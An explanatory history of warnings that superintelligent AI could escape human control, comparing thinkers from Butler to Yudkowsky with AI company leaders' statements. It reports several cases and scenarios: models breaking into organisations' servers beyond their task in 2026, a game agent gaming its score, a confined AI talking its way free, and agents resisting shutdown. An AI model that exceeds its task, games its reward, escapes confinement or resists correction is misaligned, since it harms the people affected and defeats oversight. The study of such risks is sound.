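# Warnings about superintelligence, and how AI company leaders' public statements compare with them

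## What superintelligence means and how the argument runs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have warned since at least 1951 that one might escape human control, and the heads of the companies working towards one now say similar things in public. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers date it to 1965) that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November 2026, that "something vastly beyond our understanding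 may also be beyond our control".

The two sentences sound alike, but Good's worry ends once the machine is docile, while Altman and Brockman doubt that people could control even a perfectly obedient one. None of the three argues against building such a machine. Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

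### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. An Associated Press reporter calls the term loosely defined in ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), and company leaders use it loosely. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Brockman said people could eventually see GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, as the start of AGI, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

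The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word popular, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defined it relative to AGI, as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were treating superintelligence as a matter of degree. They asked how far it should exceed people, and proposed limits that would still allow superintelligence and could rise over time.

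A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. It can become ordinary within a year as more capable models are built. The strongest models may be ones that a company uses internally and has not released.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions decide important outcomes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during testing. These agents had "gone rogue", the term ABC News uses for an agent that acts beyond its assigned task, but this was not loss of control because people could still shut the models down. Some observers pointed out that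 people had also switched off some of the guardrails beforehand.

Two other worries often come up alongside loss of control but are distinct from it. One is misuse, where a person with bad aims uses a system that does exactly what it is told. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Leaders often mention misuse and loss of control together. For example, the safety standards that Altman and Brockman propose for superintelligence are also supposed to minimise misuse by third parties. Dean Ball of OpenAI separates the two in the company's *Introducing AI Futures*, where he asks readers to be open to "risks that do not originate with malicious humans" and gives the Hugging Face incident as his example. The distinction matters because the two risks need different remedies.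 Vetting customers can reduce misuse, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

The other is job loss. Unemployment alone is not loss of control, because people who lose their jobs to machines can still vote, own property, regulate companies and have the machines switched off. The two overlap when AI takes over decisions as well as work. Altman linked them in early November 2026, when he rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems think worth rewarding. He added that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

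### The argument in six steps

Writers have made the case for loss of control in many forms. Most of them fit into six claims.

1. AI can surpass people in nearly every intellectual task. Nothing known about physics or about brains makes human ability the ceiling.
2. It may do so fast, by improving itself. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system good enough at that work could build a better system, which could then do the same.
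3. Its goals may differ from people's and may favour gaining power. Training shapes a model's behaviour without giving developers a list of its aims to inspect, and almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and an uninterrupted power supply.
4. Tests may not reveal this in time. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or it may reason in ways that people cannot follow.
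5. Even obedient systems may take decisions out of human hands. If organisations that let AI decide outperform those that wait for a person, people will hand over one decision after another, and no machine need ever disobey.
6. Competition keeps developers from stopping. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals, who may be less careful than it was.

Superhuman ability, unintended goals and inadequate tests together make one route to loss of control, though not the only one. A weak system with bad goals is a nuisance, because somebody can turn it off. Bad goals become dangerous only when the system can outplan the people in charge of it and testing misses the problem. Developers who find the problem early can retrain the model or shelve it. Anyone who firmly rejects one of these three premises has therefore rejected this route.

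The argument does not require self-improvement, since a slow climb to superintelligence could lead to the same outcome. A faster rise would leave people less time to notice a bad goal, agree on what to do and do it, so a person who expects one has reason to worry more about everything else on the list.

People could hand over decisions to AI even without hidden goals or failed tests, and perhaps without superintelligence. Ball, speaking for himself in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than human competitors can. He argues that if people only slow that business down, its owners have a powerful incentive to hand over control. The AI in his example has to be better than people at running companies, but not at nearly everything. Because the handover doesn't depend on hidden goals, a complete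 solution to alignment would answer step three but not step five, which is why the words "perfectly aligned" matter so much in Altman and Brockman's essay.

The claim about competition concerns companies and governments, and it could be true of a harmless technology, so it doesn't establish any danger by itself. It explains why people who see the danger would carry on anyway, and competition also creates the pressure behind step five.

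A route that needs several claims to hold is at most as likely as the least likely of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives 80 per cent each to superhuman ability, unintended goals, inadequate tests and unstoppable competition, assuming each time that the earlier claims hold. The chance of the whole route is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Someone who gives 50 per cent to each gets about 6 per cent. Both might say in an interview that AI could escape human control. Neither figure includes the additional chance of losing control by handing decisions over.

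### How capable AI is in late 2026

The first step in the argument is that AI can surpass people. The physicist Stephen Hawking observed that no physical law stops particles from being arranged to compute more than a brain does. Bostrom added that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second while chips run at billions of cycles per second, and that anyone with the hardware can copy a program. These points show that superintelligence is possible, but not whether anyone is close to building it. The best evidence on that comes from measurement.

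METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon. It times people on a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds at a fixed rate, generally 50 or 80 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with METR's earlier chart, which showed a doubling time of about four months.

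The models did much worse on the tasks in the same update that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, gives a plausible reason. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but poorly where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction.

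Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, thinks the gap is even wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to mark them, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping only with far shorter tasks in real research work. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's own work, at an 80 per cent success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His case uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, and this is a real weakness because the most striking claim of the autumn concerns Anthropic.

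METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that hardly anyone outside the company can therefore judge how convincing that evidence is.

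OpenAI prefers another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text; lower is better. In its published figures, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2 and further in an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reasonably concludes that perplexity captures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text, and misses what later training adds. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from that later training.

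So the AI of late 2026 is not superintelligent on any of the definitions above. It is very strong on tasks whose answers can be checked and noticeably weaker on tasks whose answers can't, and people still disagree about how much of the progress on the first will carry over to the second. OpenAI's leaders speak as though it will. In 2023 they called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Altman now says that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He has dropped the qualifier "conceivable", though the evidence on AI's judgment does not yet justify that.

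### The leaders and how to compare their statements

Eight people account for most of the statements that matter here.

- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI.
- Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president.
- Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. He hopes that the industry slows down, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic. He called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development.
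- Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.
- Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI and now runs xAI, which makes the Grok models.
- Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind the Gemini models.
- Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, whose latest models carry the name Muse.

It helps to compare a leader's statement with an older warning on four points: the claim, the reason for it, the degree of certainty, and the proposed remedy. In his best-known passage, Good claims that a docile machine would leave people safe and very well off. He calls a rapid rise in machine intelligence unquestionable and gives a reason for expecting it, but he gives no reason for expecting docility and proposes no remedy if the machine is not docile. Altman and Brockman claim only that docility "may" not be enough, on the grounds that people cannot control what they cannot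 understand. They propose limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold.

Certainty is the easiest of the four to misread. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. This is a forecast with a date and a condition, and it can later be checked against events. Altman's statement that people should not cede control to superintelligence is about what ought to happen, and someone could agree with it whether they thought the danger very likely or very remote.

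Even a close match on all four points would not prove that a leader took the idea from the earlier writer. The newsletter article *Superintelligence* (thealgorithmicbridge, 2023) notes that Altman published two blog posts on the dangers of superintelligence in February 2015, not long after Bostrom had popularised the concept. The timing suggests influence, but the idea was already widely known and decades old. In 1951 Alan Turing talked about keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", a passage that *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes alongside Good. A leader who talks about control in 2026 might have taken the idea from Turing, Good or Bostrom, or from seeing his own company's models break into someone else's servers.

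A citation, an acknowledgement or a shared colleague would be better evidence of influence. Shared colleagues are easy to find. Paul Christiano, one of the most alarmed people in AI safety, sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, according to Mother Jones. With so much contact between the people who warn about AI and the people who build it, ideas could have passed in either direction. "Echo" is therefore the safer word for a leader's statement that makes the same claim as an earlier warning, whether or not the leader got the claim from that warning.

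## Warnings by researchers and writers, 1863 to 2025

Nobody came up with all six steps at once. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of the early ideas up to 1993, traces the steps through novelists, mathematicians and a few engineers, most of whom added a piece or two to earlier ideas. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the institute now called MIRI, so he had some interest in presenting the idea as an old one. Step five, in which people hand control to machines that never rebel, came first, in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper.

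### Butler and Turing

In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, applied evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and that their usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He expected machines to end up keeping people as people keep horses and dogs. People would live quite comfortably, because the machines would still need them for feeding, repair and breeding.

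In Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines", machines gain control without wanting anything, because more people each year spend their lives tending machines they can't do without. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and if anyone called that impossible, he took it as proof that people were already slaves. This argument is unfair because it counts any reluctance to destroy the machines in his favour. The letter is also at least partly a joke (he finds a vestigial organ on a tobacco pipe). Still, it describes what people now call gradual disempowerment, a loss of influence through many separate decisions to rely on machines.

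Alan Turing cited Butler's work. He gave two radio talks around 1951 that later writers tend to treat as one. His remark about turning off the power comes from *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May. He made it as a concession, saying that even if people could keep the machines subservient that way, they should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He did not recommend the switch as a safeguard or ask whether it would work. If machines that outthink people came at all, he expected them "within the next millennium".

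Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

It is less clear whether it was a warning. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads both talks as satire of intellectuals who cared too much about their own status. On his account, Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible and hoped they would spread power more widely. That reading fits the text fairly well. Turing never gives a reason to think machines in control would do anything terrible, so the case for calling him the first person to predict catastrophe is weak.

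Turing's opponents weren't arguing about catastrophe either. In a public lecture in London in June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the intellect. Jefferson also complained, as Gonçalves records, that the idea of thinking machines encouraged harmful political dogmas and eroded religious belief. Neither Jefferson's objections nor Turing's reply addressed whether people could control such a machine, which could outplan the people in charge of it even if it felt nothing.

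### Wiener and his critics

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949, *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the machine age and rejected two drafts. In the second draft, which survives, he predicted that machines would do what people asked for rather than what they ought to have asked for. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, quotes the prediction.

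Wiener developed the idea in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game programs give fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then pick the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops now and then to review past games and adjust the weights to fit the wins better. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The old saying that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in was therefore already misleading.

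Wiener drew two conclusions that are still central to the debate. One is that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but perhaps only after it has finished. A driver who notices a wall too late hits it even if the brakes work. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disease in which the patient's muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so that he cannot stand. Similarly, a working off switch may not help if people can't follow what the machine is doing, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is a much better treatment of the switch than Turing's, because Wiener explains how a working switch can fail.

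His other conclusion was that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, people had better be sure they have given it the purpose they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival, if the scoring rules differ from what the country wants.

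Neither conclusion requires superintelligence. Wiener says that machines can escape effective control just by being faster than humans, without being more intelligent, and he thought that brains would stay ahead at the higher levels of reasoning for a long time. The bottle factory does exactly what someone told it to do and isn't seeking power. He also claims that complete intelligence and complete subservience cannot go together, but he supports this only with an analogy to clever Greek slaves and dull Roman masters, and it's the weakest part of the paper. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that the danger was real and was essentially "intellectual laziness" on the part of people.

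The press liked these warnings, and one newspaper ran the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces. Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program at IBM that learned to beat him, objected. He replied in *Science* in September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. According to the extract in Today in Science History, he argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

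Samuel gave his fullest reasons to *Fortune* magazine, in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He held that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine imitates. He thought machines might one day program other machines, and even design more powerful ones, but only after people had shown them how, so people would necessarily stay on top. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

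The argument is clear, but its main premise has turned out to be false. Developers now get capable models by training them on enormous amounts of data, without first understanding how intelligence works. Samuel also conceded more than he noticed by allowing that a machine could have subsidiary intentions. In the later case for loss of control, the trouble comes from exactly these intentions, which nobody wrote down but which follow from the goal the machine already has.

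Burck took a third fear more seriously, that people would give up important decisions because computers produce such tidy answers. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had argued this in *Science*, adding that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Burck thought their case one-sided but said that only fools would ignore it. He expected business to police itself, because a company that abdicated its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. In Dean Ball's argument about AI-run companies, described earlier, competition instead pushes companies to hand decisions over. They can both be right, because trusting a machine puts a company at a disadvantage while the machine's judgment is worse than its managers' and at an advantage once it is better.

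### From Good to Vinge

I. J. Good contributed step two, self-improvement, and its usual name, the intelligence explosion. By 1959 he was saying that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". As Gizmodo points out, later writers tend to quote his 1965 paper without its proviso about docility, which makes his conditional statement seem unconditional.

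Good returned to the off switch in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He wrote that the machine might recommend well-paid older men with no fear for their jobs as its operators, and could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed, and later imprisoned. Guarding the switch would not help, because each of these moves works through advice that people accept, so Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation. He wanted an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, but none had happened by then.

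The part of the case about competition is nearly as old. Cade wrote in 1966 that a government would get poor advice from its machine if it limited what the machine could know, but would in effect surrender to the machine's judgment if it set no limits. Nations that surrendered would dominate the rest, so every major power would have to choose between rule by its own machine and rule by another country's. Cade's argument includes both step five and step six. The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he argued for building them anyway because a culture that stopped growing would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not handle.

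Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He called that point the "singularity".

His own addition to the argument concerns locking the machine up. If you were confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you and asked you for advice, he thought, you could surely find helpful advice, over some years of your time, that would incidentally set you free. Five years of your thinking would take less than three minutes of their time. The argument assumes that the difference in speed is that large and that the masters act on the advice.

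Vinge thought that competition made the singularity impossible to prevent, but that people could still choose the starting conditions. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one scenario among several and called it "a little extreme".

### Joy, Yudkowsky and Omohundro

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, noting that the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying machine or organism can spread from a single mistake.

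Joy also revived Butler's worry about dependence, quoting a passage that had disturbed him before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complicated that switching the machines off would be suicide. Joy proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and society, replied that he had imagined technology advancing quickly while society stayed the same, leaving out the laws, institutions and habits that usually change along with it. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but it assumes that society has time to react, which Wiener had questioned.

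In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty and without a degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to bring about superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky soon decided that a superintelligence would not be good by default, and in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he treated the design of its goals as an engineering problem that someone had to solve before building one. His 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* contains the best-known statement of the idea that an AI might kill people without hating them, because it has another use for their atoms.

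In the chapter, Yudkowsky also warned against picturing AI as a kind of person. He thought this misled both optimists, who expect gratitude from the machine, and pessimists, who expect resentment.

The institute, which was founded to hasten superintelligence, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It worked mainly on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should make decisions and accept correction, but by its own account this work did not go well enough. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

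In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent this. For example, a chess robot would resist being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged. This argument is the core of instrumental convergence, and it offered a theory of the subsidiary intentions that Samuel had left unexplained.

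### Bostrom and Russell

*Superintelligence* (2014) assembled these pieces into one argument, which is the main reason people cite Bostrom more than anyone before him. The book begins with the routes to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation and genetic selection, and with how fast the last stretch might go. If it goes fast, the leading project may gain a lead large enough to take over the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. He then adds the orthogonality thesis (high intelligence can serve almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence. Together, these ideas imply that the first superintelligence could shape the whole future, might have goals unconnected to human welfare, and would have reasons to remove anyone in its way. Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

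In most of the remaining chapters, Bostrom considers what could be done about it. He describes two approaches, which are limiting what the system can do, for instance by isolating it or fitting tripwires that shut it down, and shaping its goals. He regards the limits as temporary, since a superintelligence that can affect nothing is useless and someone will eventually let it act. Shaping its goals is hard for the reason Wiener gave, that a machine may pursue the goal it was given in a way nobody intended. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into a grin.

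In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that many of his points are probably wrong. His long discussion of how to get a concept like happiness into a machine at all now looks dated, because models trained on human writing pick up a decent grasp of such concepts along the way. But his argument depends on whether a machine would act on what people want, which is different from understanding it.

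Many AI researchers dismissed the book. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing progress on narrow tasks with progress towards machines with intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the field's main American society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked about timing, and that the answers were little evidence of whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

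Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he blames the textbook's own approach for the danger. In that approach, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose and cites King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it. Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what these are and learn about them from what people do.

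A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Russell's example is a robot that may book a hotel for its owner. The robot is uncertain how much she would value the booking, and treats every value from −40 to +60 as equally likely. If it goes ahead, the expected value is the average, +10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she approves, for an average value of +30. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action, deferring has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than E[U] or 0.

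The robot gains nothing by asking once it is certain what the human wants, and asking can leave it worse off if she often makes mistakes, because a robot that trusts its own estimate more than her judgment does better by ignoring her. Russell was the first to show that a machine could have a reason to accept the off switch, but nobody has yet turned that into a method for training a large model.

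### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. In May 2023 Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

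His reason was technical. For years he had tried to make artificial networks work more like brains because he assumed brains were better. He now suspected the reverse. GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet it seemed to know far more than any one person. Thousands of copies of a digital model can also learn different things and share them directly, while people have to share what they know by talking, which is slow. Turing had also expected machines to have an advantage because they don't die and can teach each other, though Hinton reached his view through his own research. Hinton also gave the *Times* a version of step six, saying he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't.

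Bengio changed his mind in the same months. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might come within a few years or decades. His essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) argues that brains are biological machines, so a computer could learn as well as they do, and would then surpass them because of its advantages in speed, memory and copying. The essay concludes that such a computer could be catastrophically dangerous if it also acted on its own towards goals that did not strictly include human welfare.

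Bengio concluded that developers might get much of the benefit of AI from a system that explains and predicts without acting to pursue goals, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build one. He has also written about how hard it was to accept that his life's work might do great harm, and he thinks this reluctance kept him from taking the arguments seriously earlier.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the other two prizewinners. He called the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" and argued that the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. Still, ignorance of the technology could no longer explain the worry, because Hinton and Bengio had understood how neural networks work for decades. They now expected the networks to outdo people sooner than they had previously thought.

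### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die.

The argument starts from how companies make models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the output improves, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line, so they get a working system without knowing why it works. The book argues that training a model to succeed at hard tasks produces something that behaves as though it wants things, because succeeding involves persisting through obstacles. What it wants will differ somewhat from what its trainers intended, just as natural selection "trained" people to spread their genes and they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. On this account, a superintelligence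 with slightly odd preferences would have no particular use for human beings, and they would lose any conflict with it.

In the middle of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, copies itself and spreads an engineered disease. They say the details are invented, but compare their confidence in the outcome to that of someone playing a much stronger chess engine, who can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. In the last part, they argue that developers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and call for an international halt.

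The book became a bestseller and divided its reviewers. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called it readable but its argument fatally flawed, and Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* considered the whole debate a distraction from the harm AI companies do now. The more useful criticism came from people who share much of the worry. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, objected that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in capability, for which it offers little argument. Without one, she said, developers could learn from weaker systems as they went along. The philosopher William MacAskill criticized the comparison between AI training and evolution, because developers can inspect, test and retrain a model repeatedly, and natural selection could do none of this with people.

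Those two objections weaken the title's claim of certainty more than they weaken the case for danger. If capability rises gradually and developers have better tools than evolution had, disaster is no longer the only possible outcome, but neither point makes it unlikely. Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the book warmly, took roughly this view. He was less certain of disaster than the book's authors but still alarmed.

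### Whether the warnings were vague

Several of the forecasts in these warnings have dates, as do some forecasts by people who disagree with them. The common complaint that such warnings make no testable claims still has some merit. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 history of the field, describes most thought on the subject before 2000 as "extremely speculative".

| Who | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
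|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Thirty years late: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Friends of Wiener, 1960 | Master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | Right: the machine Belle earned a US master's rating in 1983 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Open for four more years |
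| Etzioni's respondents, 2016 | 92.5 per cent say more than 25 years, or never | Open until 2041 |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Open until 2043 |

The early optimists about AI made poor predictions here and misled anyone who relied on them for step one. Simon also said in 1957 that the range of problems machines could handle would match the human mind's "in a visible future", though Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that he gave no explicit timeline. Vinge gave specific years because a friend had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years.

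Dates are a poor test of the warnings, however, because a person can be right about a danger and wrong about when it will come. Wiener gave no year for his, but he made the most checkable claim of anyone before 2000, that a learning machine scored on points will win the points at the expense of what people wanted. OpenAI researchers saw a clear example in 2016, when they trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, catching fire and ramming other boats as it did so. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent higher than human players on average. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write up the result.

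Omohundro's claim can also be tested, because researchers can give a model a task, threaten to switch it off and watch what it does. Samuel's claim was testable too, and it turned out to be wrong. Butler, Turing and Joy, by contrast, mostly raised possibilities. Butler insisted that the machines' supremacy was only a question of time but never said how much time, so his prediction can't be shown to be wrong. Bostrom said he was describing possibilities, although he also reported a survey of experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

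Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the hardest to classify as testable or untestable. They decline to give a date or a route, and nobody can safely run the experiment that would confirm their conclusion. But most of their book depends on the claim that training gives models aims their developers didn't intend, and that claim leads to predictions about systems that exist now. If those predictions failed, most of the book's argument would fail too. Even if they held, Collier's question of whether developers could learn enough from the weaker models before building a stronger one would remain.

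## Company leaders' statements, 2014 to 2025

Elon Musk was the first of these leaders to take the warning to a mass audience. On 3 August 2014, a month after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, he tweeted that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints another of his tweets from that day, in which he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk did not explain how machines might succeed people, although Butler had done so when he raised the same worry in 1863.

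On 24 October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". He said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. In Silicon Republic's fuller quotation, he also called AI "probably" the biggest existential threat, "if I had to guess". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had called for international regulation, but overstated his certainty by writing that he had spoken in no uncertain terms.

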